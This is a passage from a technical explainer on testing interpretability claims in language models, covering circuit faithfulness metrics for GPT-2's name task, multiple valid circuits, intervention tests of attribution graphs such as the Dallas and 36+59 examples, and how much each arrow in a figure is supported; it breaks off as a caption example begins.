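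A prediction about new sentences supports the diagram more strongly than these scores might suggest. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this way to cause errors without the circuit.

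### How the score depends on the test

The paper contains two values for the intact circuit's gap. The main text implies about 3.10, or 87% of the model's gap, but the minimality table starts from 2.62, which would be 74%. The two calculations may have used different samples of sentences, and later work shows that such details matter a great deal.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) changes the test while keeping the circuit fixed. The original test ablated whole heads at specific token positions by replacing their outputs with averages.

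| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
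| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last change can greatly alter the score. Suppose the gap is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit on one prompt, and 0.1 for the model and 1 for the circuit on another. Dividing the averages gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.1) = 98%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without the outliers, the percentages varied widely, so the circuit and the model disagree on many prompts despite a good average.

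When they ablated connections and kept the token positions separate, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. This is their most awkward result, because this test best matches the diagram, which shows connections at particular positions. The excluded connections probably include some that favour "John", much as turning off the rest of the model made "her" more likely after "The princess lost". An author who saw 87% would be encouraged, but with a score far above 100% might have looked for the missing connections that favour "John" and drawn a different circuit.

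Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing connections if the diagram shows connections, and testing positions if it specifies positions. The replacement value has no single right answer, because it helps define the task. They illustrate this with a tiny hand-built model that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that signal with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the position information, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct answers to different questions. For the name task, using zeros would require the circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next, whereas averages already supply that information.

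### A faithful circuit that misses the model's mistakes

An average gap mostly reflects the prompts that the model gets right, since there are so many of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the 26-head circuit separately on the model's mistakes. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the score with the circuit ablated too and 1 is the intact model's score. With averages as replacement values, the circuit scored 0.956. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

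A rule that always picked the right name would agree with the model on every correct answer and on none of its mistakes. The circuit is close to such a rule, so it is a better explanation of how GPT-2 small could do the task than of what GPT-2 small does. The result depends on the replacement values, as Miller and colleagues would expect. With values from individual sentences, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes, but the overall score fell to 0.644 and agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

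Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes. They added 63 nodes, each a head at a particular position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model had got 225 wrong. The share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Adding the same number of random nodes did worse, and so did biasing the output towards the repeated name. In one case they traced, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the circuit's answer changed from "Sara" to the model's answer, "Courtney". The original diagram therefore omits influences on the heads it shows, as well as separate routes around them.

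### Is there only one circuit to find?

People write about "the" circuit for a task, which assumes there is only one. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the usual procedure for finding circuits builds in this assumption without testing it. The researcher averages scores over all the examples and the algorithm returns a single circuit, so the result can't show whether the model handles some examples differently.

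The assumption that a behaviour has a single explanation fails in networks small enough to check exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate circuit in networks they had trained on simple logical functions. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

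Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the name task. They searched for a small set of connections with which the model still chose the right name when everything else was set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and the model chose the right name every time with either set. They shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both sets, compared with about 46 expected by chance. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

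Chen and colleagues distinguish these alternatives from backup heads because, in their view, the alternatives are active in normal operation, not only after something breaks. Their experiments show that each set can do the task alone, but it is less clear that the intact model relies on each of them. When the researchers removed the first set and kept everything else, including more than 90% of the second, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. If the sets behaved like two paths joined by OR, the second would have kept working. The 96 shared connections may be crucial, or the rest of the model may interfere once either set is missing.

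Their smallest example is a subgraph with three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With no input to its queries or keys, the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the subgraph gets the right answer from how often each name appears, without any of the steps in the 2022 diagram.

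The circuits' similarity also depends on the goal of the search. Chen and colleagues repeated an existing method with two goals. When a circuit only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. Much of the variety therefore comes from using an easy test, and a stricter test narrows the choice, though not to a single circuit.

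### Different diagrams of one mechanism

If two searches return different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have represented the same mechanism differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, June 2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They used a copying task in which the model receives five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should produce the target. The researchers made versions of the task with words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed version. They ran a standard search algorithm three times on each version in five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

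The circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, and in four of the five models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. Based on these results alone, an author could have published separate diagrams for rare and common words.

The researchers then tested whether the differences affected accuracy. They took the connections that every version shared, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the connections came from and by an average of 0.733 on the rest, which is 97% as much. Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%.

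They also swapped the model's internal state at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, as it did for swaps within a band. This is stronger evidence for a single mechanism than the transfer results, because it doesn't depend on the circuits.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. They used separate ablations to confirm that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task, with ratios of 94%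 to 99%.

Most of the variation seems to come from the search. Even within one band, only 21–27% of the connections in the largest model appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the data can determine which one the algorithm keeps. In the largest model, keeping only the connections common to all five versions recovered just 14% of the circuit's accuracy. Keeping those found in at least three of the five recovered nearly all of it in every model but the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections found in a majority of runs.

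They also found that the usual way of scoring a circuit can overstate its accuracy. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. For the connections common to all five versions, this raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 compared with keeping only the selected connections. Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the name circuit, which scored higher when they tested individual connections. Neither test is always stricter, so a score means little unless readers know which test produced it.

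The copying study varied only word frequency, and its circuits don't separate token positions or the different signals that one head can carry, so it doesn't show that all differences between circuits are unimportant. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied those signals on the name task by tracing, for each prompt, which earlier contributions a head needed to attend where it did. The circuits fell into clear groups. In GPT-2 small the groups depended heavily on the order of the names, and in a Pythia model on smaller changes of wording. The same heads took part across groups but received different signals, which the researchers interpret as different ways of identifying the right name.

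So diagrams with different boxes can describe the same mechanism. A single diagram can also cover several mechanisms. The 2022 diagram averages over both name orders, which may partly explain why its score depends on the order.

The GPT-2 diagram also doesn't describe language models in general. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the same task without first specifying an algorithm for either. They made variants of each model by changing parts outside its known circuit, then checked whether a model's internal representations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of another model. Scores range from 0, when two models can always be distinguished this way, to 1, when they can't be. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Pythia models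 can also complete the sentence with "Mary", but they probably don't do it the way the GPT-2 diagram shows.

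## Testing an attribution graph by intervention

Testing an attribution graph is harder than testing a circuit of attention heads, because the graph's features aren't parts of the original model. The experimenter has to write a feature's effect into the original model, then check whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts. Some of these predictions can hardly fail, so how strongly a successful test supports the graph depends on details that may not appear in the figure, such as which layers the experimenter held fixed.

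### Constrained and iterative patching

An experimenter turns off a transcoder feature by calculating what it would have contributed to each MLP's output and subtracting that amount. A cross-layer feature writes at many layers, so subtracting its contribution at each one while the model runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 1 unit at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP produces its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. If the experimenter subtracts the unit at layer 2, the layer-3 MLP stops producing its own. The experimenter also subtracts a unit at layer 3, which leaves −1 instead of 0. This excess can grow over later layers.

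Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the activations of the transcoder's features.
2. Choose a source feature, a steering factor M and a range of layers.
3. At each layer ℓ in the range, change the recorded MLP output by (M − 1) · a · d^ℓ, where a is the feature's normal activation and d^ℓ is the vector it writes at that layer.
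4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values, so that the MLPs there can't respond to the change.
5. Run the rest of the model. The later MLPs work normally, but the attention patterns stay as recorded.
6. Compare the other features and the logits with their original values.

A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution once. A factor of −1 removes it twice over, and −5 removes it six times over.

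This method blocks some real effects. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, the change can alter the input to a feature in layer 3. But that feature's effects through the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 are partly or wholly lost, because the experimenter has already fixed those MLPs' outputs.

Iterative patching keeps these effects:

1. Change the source feature and update what it writes.
2. Use the altered residual stream to recompute the features that read at the next layer, and update what they write.
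3. Repeat until the end of the range.
4. Put the resulting residual stream into the original model and run the remaining layers.

The drawback is that the transcoder computes everything inside the range in place of the original model. Each round of recomputing features also adds some error, which the next round takes as input. With a long range, the experimenter would mostly be testing the transcoder against itself. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's arrows because it limits indirect effects.

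### Guaranteed and informative results

Ameisen and colleagues use a chain of features to explain the main weakness of these tests. Feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes token X more likely. Suppose A reads at layer 1, B at layer 4 and C at layer 8. A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to B, so the edge between them is 3. B gets another 2 units of input from elsewhere. The experimenter sets A to zero, with an intervention range that ends at layer 4.

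B's input now has to fall from 5 to 2, because the edge was calculated by multiplying what A writes by what B reads, using the recorded attention patterns. The experiment removes the same vectors under the same attention patterns and measures B in the same way, and no MLP in the original model changes its output in response along the way. The result is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where B reads, and nearly guaranteed for direct effects in general.

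The effect on C tests whether the graph describes the original model. B isn't part of that model, so C will change as predicted only if the original MLPs between B and C respond to the missing signal in the way the graph shows. If the transcoder learned B only as a convenient way to imitate the MLP outputs, C may stay as active as before.

| Observation after suppressing A | Could it have come out otherwise? |
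|---|---|
| B falls | Hardly, because the measurement repeats the calculation behind the arrow |
| C falls | Yes, because the original MLPs have to pass the effect on |
| The logit of X falls | Yes, for the same reason |
| A later feature outside the chain stays the same | Yes, because the original model may have a route that the graph lacks |

Testing the links of a chain one at a time therefore can't establish the chain. An experimenter could suppress A and watch B, then suppress B with an intervention range that ends at layer 8 and watch C. Both tests would succeed even if the original model had no such chain. The experimenter can tell whether the links form a chain only by measuring how suppressing A affects C and the output.

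Even a fall in C doesn't prove that the effect went through B, because A may have another route to C. To check, the experimenter could suppress A again while keeping B's contribution at its normal value. If C now hardly changes, the effect went through B.

Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own figures, effects after the patched range can differ from what the graph predicts. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or a predicted multi-step effect may not exist in the original model. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and don't have these problems. A failed prediction isn't conclusive either, since other parts of the model may compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

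A prediction can include how an intervention's effect changes with the end of its layer range. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features mostly affect "DAG" through groups in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as they extended the range towards the last layer, because a range that covers all the intermediate groups prevents them from passing the change on.

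### The Dallas question

The graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has a two-step path in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The "capital" features also activate a "say a capital" group. The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They also traced the same question with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" as the middle step and "Sacramento" as the answer. When they then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

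| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Suppressing "Dallas" lowers "Texas" | Little, if the patched range reaches the layers where "Texas" reads |
| Suppressing "Dallas" lowers "say Austin" | Some route from "Dallas" to "Austin", either through "Texas" or by the shortcut |
| Suppressing "Dallas" barely affects "say a capital" | The lack of an arrow between them |
| Suppressing "Dallas" makes the model name other state capitals | Separate routes for the state and for the request for a capital |
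| Suppressing "capital" lowers "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affects "Texas" | The same separation, tested from the other side |
| Suppressing "say a capital" leads to answers that aren't capitals | The path from "say a capital" to the output |
| Replacing "Texas" with "California" gives "Sacramento" | The path from the state to the answer |

The swap is the most convincing result because it predicts one specific answer, which general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a philosophical critique of a newer interpretability method, treats the swap as the best available standard for checking an explanation. Šekrst and Geld argue that the check is partly independent of the transcoder because the original model produces the answer. A substitute that misrepresented the original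 would tend to predict effects that did not appear. But the swapped features still belong to the transcoder, so they think the check reduces the problem without solving it.

The swap doesn't test the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", because the experimenters supplied "California" themselves. It also doesn't measure the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The "Dallas" features remained in place during the swap and could still promote "Austin", so the injected features had to outweigh them. They may have done so only because the injection was strong.

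A model could answer the original question mainly by the shortcut and still pass the swap test. It would only need to know that Sacramento is the capital of California and to use that knowledge when someone supplies "California". In the newer method, researchers edit a description of the model's internal state and steer the model with the difference. Šekrst and Geld similarly point out that the model may just be responding to the content the researchers put in, much as it would to a sentence in the prompt.

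The results in the table are good evidence that the two-step path exists, but they don't show how much it contributes relative to the shortcut. Two further measurements would help determine this. Setting "Texas" to zero and leaving "Dallas" alone would show how much "Austin" normally depends on the middle step. Suppressing "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its normal level would show how much the shortcut contributes.

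Evidence from another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also points to separate routes for the state and the request for a capital. Arora and colleagues steered automatically formed groups of its neurons, without using a transcoder. When they steered a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%, so the model still identified the state but no longer named its capital. When they steered the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" remained the top answer, but at 52.7%, compared with 96.5% when they steered some of the less relevant groups. The next most likely tokens were "Oklahoma" at 22.1%, probably the start of "Oklahoma City", and "Atlanta" at 11.8%, so the model still tended to name a state capital but was less sure of the state. The remaining support for "Austin" could come from a shortcut, from neurons in other groups or from steering too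 weak to remove the state completely.

At their best settings, Birardi and Paulo's swaps worked for most pairs of US states in Gemma-2 (2B), so Texas and California were probably not just a lucky choice.

### The sum 36 + 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has two main kinds of path. One kind works out the final digit from the 6 and the 9, and the other estimates the size of the sum. Together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this account in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting each group of features to −1 times its normal activation.

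Suppressing the features for either number's final digit lowered activity along the whole final-digit path, including the features for "6 + 9" and for sums ending in 5. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for either number's rough size lowered activity along the size path but not the final-digit path. This is strong evidence that the paths are separate, because a general disruption would have lowered both.

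The answers themselves are harder to interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to take numerical explanations of them, which they call "numerology", with a grain of salt. When they suppressed the "6" features, the model confidently answered 98. One possible explanation is that the model used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, and kept the tens digit from the size path. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "9" features should have made the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91.

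The graph doesn't predict 98 anyway. It shows that the "6 + 9" features lose an input, but not that the remaining digit takes the place of the missing one. One match in two attempts is also weak support for the story. If each suppression simply produced a random wrong final digit, the chance of at least one match would be

1 − (8/9)² ≈ 21%.

What both answers do support is the claim about separate paths, because the final digit changed and the answer stayed in the nineties.

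Two other suppressions give evidence about how the paths combine. Suppressing the "6 + 9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, as expected if the size path can narrow the sum to a few numbers but can't choose among them. Suppressing the later feature for sums ending in 95 spread the answers over a wider band. Ameisen and colleagues think this band may come from the "sum near 92" features.

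Interventions also support the two paths in the Michael Jordan graph. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" feature group strongly affected the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. If one group had worked mainly through the other, suppressing the earlier one should have sharply lowered the later one's activity.

### What the experimenter can choose

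Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They made four reasonable choices that help an effect show up, though all four limit what the result can prove.

Setting features to zero often changes the output too little to notice, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that the features play the expected role but that the intervention captures only part of the mechanism. For example, suppose the model's signal for Texas has a strength of 10 and the chosen features account for 4 of it. Setting them to zero leaves 6, and multiplying them by −1 leaves 2. If the rest of the signal points in the same direction, multiplying them by −1.5 removes the whole signal.

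Negative steering puts features in a state that never occurs naturally, because transcoder features never have negative activations. It can show that the model is sensitive to a direction, but not that the features' normal contribution was necessary, because even a feature that normally contributes very little could have a large effect at −10 times its activation. An author claiming necessity should also report the result at zero, even if it is small.

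**Large injections.** When the researchers add features from another prompt, they often set them well above their typical activation. Lindsey and colleagues needed larger injections on the Dallas prompt when the replacement wasn't a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on that prompt. That may be right, and if so, the need for larger injections would be evidence that the mechanism is specific to states. But the further an injection exceeds a feature's typical activation, the less the result shows about what the model does at ordinary strengths.

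Many features contribute to the same step, so changing one may have little effect. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), which used constrained patching on Gemma-2 (2B), also found that changing one feature rarely changed the answer's logit, while changing a group could change it a great deal. Testing a group is therefore reasonable, but it supports only the arrow between two boxes. It doesn't show that each feature belongs in its box or that the separate edges have the right sizes. Groups also differ in size, so the same steering factor can mean very different amounts of change.

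Constrained patching has no single correct end layer. Ending the range early leaves out what the feature writes later, while ending it late blocks the knock-on effects. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several end layers and use the one with the greatest effect. If five end layers lowered a logit by 0.2, 0.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1, the figure would show a drop of 1.1, although the average is 0.42.

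The largest effect found by searching over strengths and end layers may be the best estimate of what a feature can do. But the search would also exaggerate the importance of an irrelevant feature, so the controls need the same search. Friedman and Song measure the effect of each set of features, including the random ones, at its own best strength and end layer. All their effects are probably inflated, but the comparison between sets is fairer.

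These freedoms matter less when the prediction is a specific output, such as "Sacramento", than when it is only a drop in a logit, because even Birardi and Paulo's random features could lower a logit.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the validation in their case studies as "very coarse". They usually change several features together and check whether the effects are in the predicted direction. The graph makes much finer predictions. Ideally, a researcher could use it to predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other.

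### How well graphs predict interventions in general

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that didn't depend on choosing an interesting case. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output, which was a better predictor than its activation. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep.

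They then tested the connections between features by ablating each feature in the layer where it reads and the next two layers, and recording how much each later feature changed relative to its normal activation. Across 20 prompts, the average rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect. For this kind of intervention, strong connections in the graph usually correspond to strong effects in the original model.

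The 0.72 correlation has three limitations. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of the effect, which means a connection with the wrong sign could still count as a success. A rank correlation also shows only that stronger connections tend to have larger effects, not that the graph predicts how large those effects are. The result probably also includes some pairs whose direct effects were nearly guaranteed, because targets in the next two layers read within the patched range. Separate scores for nearby and distant targets would show how much of the correlation comes from knock-on effects.

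In another test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original 18-layer model, with attention fixed in both, and compared how the internal state changed at each later layer. In some trials they changed an earlier feature, and in others they added either a vector that a feature reads or a random vector. They consider changes to earlier features the most realistic, because random vectors may point in directions the model hardly uses.

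One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Their appendix gives a range of about 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest dictionary, so 0.8 may be nearer the top of the range than the middle. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. If this error is relative to the squared size of the true change, the two numbers fit together. With a cosine of 0.8, even a prediction of the ideal length leaves

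1 − 0.8² = 0.36

of the squared change unexplained. So one layer on, the substitute seems to get the size of the change about right, and most of the error is in the direction.

As errors compound over more layers, the directions gradually become less similar and the sizes can become badly wrong. The researchers suspect that normalisation is partly responsible, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps the old scaling factors.

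Larger dictionaries reconstructed the original activity more accurately, but their responses to changes matched the original model's slightly less well in direction and had larger errors in size. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate in direction as cross-layer ones. In the largest per-layer transcoders, errors built up slightly faster after several layers, perhaps because cross-layer features give shorter paths.

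The researchers acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies, and they suspect several causes. One likely reason is that the case studies set an easier test. They require only that a few chosen groups move in the right direction, and the experimenter can adjust the strength and layers of the intervention, whereas the systematic test compares the model's whole internal state. A path across a few layers in a figure therefore deserves more trust than a long path of the same apparent strength, unless an experiment has followed the effect to the end of the long path.

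### Transcoders that reach the right output in the wrong way

A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs and still respond differently to a change. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal and preliminary note, shows this with a network that returns the absolute value of each number it receives. The network handles each number separately, as

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i),

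where ReLU turns negative values into zero. On ordinary training data, a transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear repeatedly in about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer for it. The original network had nothing of the kind.

In a simplified version, the extra feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), it writes 3 − 2 = 1 to each, which is correct. If the first input changes to 0.5, the original network returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the transcoder's feature falls to 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph drawn for the repeated input would therefore show the first input affecting all three outputs, although in the original network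 it affects only the first.

The extra feature lowered the transcoder's sparsity penalty, because one active feature is penalised less than three. Such features appeared when the data contained repetition and the training penalised active features, and more repetition or a stronger penalty made them more likely. Real training text contains many repeated passages. A language model may well memorise some of them, and a feature for such a passage would then be correct. But the transcoder's output on that passage can't show whether the model memorised it or only the transcoder did.

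An experimenter can detect an invented feature by making small changes to the input and checking whether the original model's response matches the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another failure, in which the graph skips steps. Skipped steps are harder to test for because the graph has no node for them that the experimenter could suppress.

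Olah also tried to prevent the problem during training by penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the MLP's Jacobian has nonzero entries only where the input and output have the same position, while the transcoder's also has them between the first input and the second and third outputs. The penalty removed the memorised feature in the toy model, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

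Jacobian matching may not transfer easily to language models. A transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also argues that a perfect match may be undesirable, because superposition adds small entries to the Jacobian that don't correspond to anything the feature is meant to represent.

### Tests by other researchers

Friedman and Song changed the original model's knowledge and examined the effect on the graph. In one example, they edited the weights of Gemma-2 (2B) so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They traced the same prompt before and after the edit with the same cross-layer transcoder, and selected features that had appeared or disappeared. They then patched these features in the unedited model to see whether this would raise "Rome" or lower "Paris".

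Across 24 such edits, the researchers compared the top 5% of their selected features with equally large sets chosen by influence in the graph. Their features raised the new answer's logit, relative to the average logit, by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the sets chosen by influence. The two sets lowered the old answer about equally (−42.4 and −41.3), and influence did better at this when the researchers selected features more strictly. This independently supports the idea that influence finds features that matter to the model's existing answer.

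The size of the drop also shows how strong these interventions can be. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 divides a token's odds by about 150. A fall of more than 40 does far more than remove the model's normal reason for answering "Paris", so it is hard to read as a measure of what those features usually contribute.

The edits also showed how well a transcoder represents the model after its mechanism changes. In a separate set of 20 edits, the graph's replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. The more lenient completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Friedman and Song think the error nodes took over what the transcoder could no longer represent. The drop in replacement score was a sign that the graph was missing something, but a reader who saw only the completeness score could easily have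 overlooked the problem.

*DifFRACT* tests attribution graphs in image generators, mainly FLUX.1 [schnell], using a procedure that avoids some of the problems above. The researchers replace the MLP that contains a feature with its transcoder and multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor, usually at every position and generation step. They let the rest of the model run normally, including attention and 41 later blocks that the graph doesn't cover, and then judge the finished image. Because so much of the original model can respond, the calculation behind an arrow doesn't guarantee a visible effect. But replacing the MLP could itself change the image, so comparing different interventions is more informative than comparing a single before-and-after pair.

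The researchers ran ten of their experiments on sets of prompts and had annotators answer a fixed question about each pair of images without knowing which images came from an intervention. Five experiments had three annotators, who agreed well, and the other five had one. Blind labelling is especially useful here because someone who expects an object to change colour may see the change in an ambiguous image.

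One experiment tested whether steering could correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour instead of the one in the prompt. With the same total amount of steering, steering features chosen from the graph fixed the colour more often than steering the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than steering features chosen because they were often active at the same time as the target. The second comparison is more useful because it shows that the graph adds information beyond which features occur together. The colour result also held in FLUX.1 [dev], and the effect was in the same direction in SD3.5-medium.

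The researchers looked at roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs in an exploratory search for cases. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked, which reduces the bias towards successes. Because they judged only the final image, their results are stronger evidence that the chosen features are useful than that any particular arrow between them is correct.

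## Writing the caption and judging a published figure

Most figures have more arrows than experiments, so before writing a caption, the author has to work out how much evidence each arrow has.

### Grades of support for an arrow

Suppose a figure has three boxes, A, B and C, with arrows from A to B and from B to C. The table lists six grades of support and the strongest wording each permits.

| Grade | What the author has done | Wording it permits |
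|---|---|---|
| Computed only | Calculated the arrow in the replacement model | "In the replacement model, A adds to B's input on this prompt." |
| Guaranteed check | Suppressed A and seen B fall within the patched layers | The same wording as for "computed only" |
| Knock-on effect | Suppressed A and seen C fall beyond the patched layers | "On this prompt, suppressing A in the original model lowers C." |
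| Predicted output | Changed A and got the answer that the graph predicted | "On this prompt, replacing A with D changes the answer from X to Y." |
| Repeated | Run the same test on prompts chosen in advance | "This happened on 41 of the 50 prompts we tried." |
| Rival paths tested | Suppressed A while holding B at its normal level, and compared the effects | "Most of A's effect on the answer goes through B." |

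A check whose result is guaranteed mostly repeats the calculation, so it doesn't justify stronger wording than the calculation alone. It can reveal a bug in the code, but not a difference between the replacement model and the original.

The caption should include how many prompts the author tested and whether they compared rival paths, because readers can't infer either from the other details. An author can run a weak test on a thousand prompts, or compare two paths carefully on a single prompt. Even a careful comparison supports only "mostly through B", not "only through B", since there may be routes that nobody tested.

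None of the grades on this list justifies an arrow's thickness. To justify it, the author has to compare the sizes of the predicted and measured effects. If the caption relies on there being no arrow between two boxes, that needs evidence too. Suppressing one box and finding the other unchanged is good evidence that they are separate, but a missing arrow in a pruned graph is not.

Authors can also show the grades in the drawing, for example by using grey for arrows they have only computed and black for arrows with a knock-on effect or a predicted output. Many readers skip captions, but they would at least see that the arrows differ.

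### The Dallas figure, arrow by arrow

The figure for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has better evidence than most, but its arrows still have very different grades:

| Arrow | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | Guaranteed check or knock-on effect | It depends on whether "Texas" reads within the patched layers |
| "capital" to "say a capital" | Guaranteed check or knock-on effect | The same |
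| "Texas" to "say Austin" | Predicted output | Swapping in "California" gave "Sacramento" |
| "say a capital" to "say Austin" | Predicted output, but less specific | Suppression gave answers that weren't capitals |
| "Dallas" to "say Austin" | Computed only | No experiment separated this shortcut from the path through "Texas" |

The first arrow represents the claim that the model works out which state Dallas is in, one of the two steps in the explanation. The swap doesn't test this arrow, and a reader can't grade it without knowing the layer range.

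The swap tests the whole route from the state to the answer, not just the arrow to "say Austin", so it could succeed even if part of the effect bypassed that box.

No arrow for Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the "repeated" grade. Lindsey and colleagues tried several replacements for Texas, which makes the swap more convincing, but they used the same question each time. Birardi and Paulo made swaps on many questions, but in a different model. No arrow gets the "rival paths tested" grade either, because nobody has measured the two paths separately in Claude.

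Experiments support two of the gaps, between "Dallas" and "say a capital" and between "capital" and "Texas". A caption can therefore describe the state and the request for a capital as largely separate on this prompt.

### Two captions for the same figure

A loose caption might read:

> Claude works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls that the capital of Texas is Austin.

This is easy to understand and may be roughly right. But it presents the two-step path as the only one, and it seems to describe how Claude answers such questions in general. It also omits the fact that the arrows come from a substitute model.

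A more accurate caption might read:

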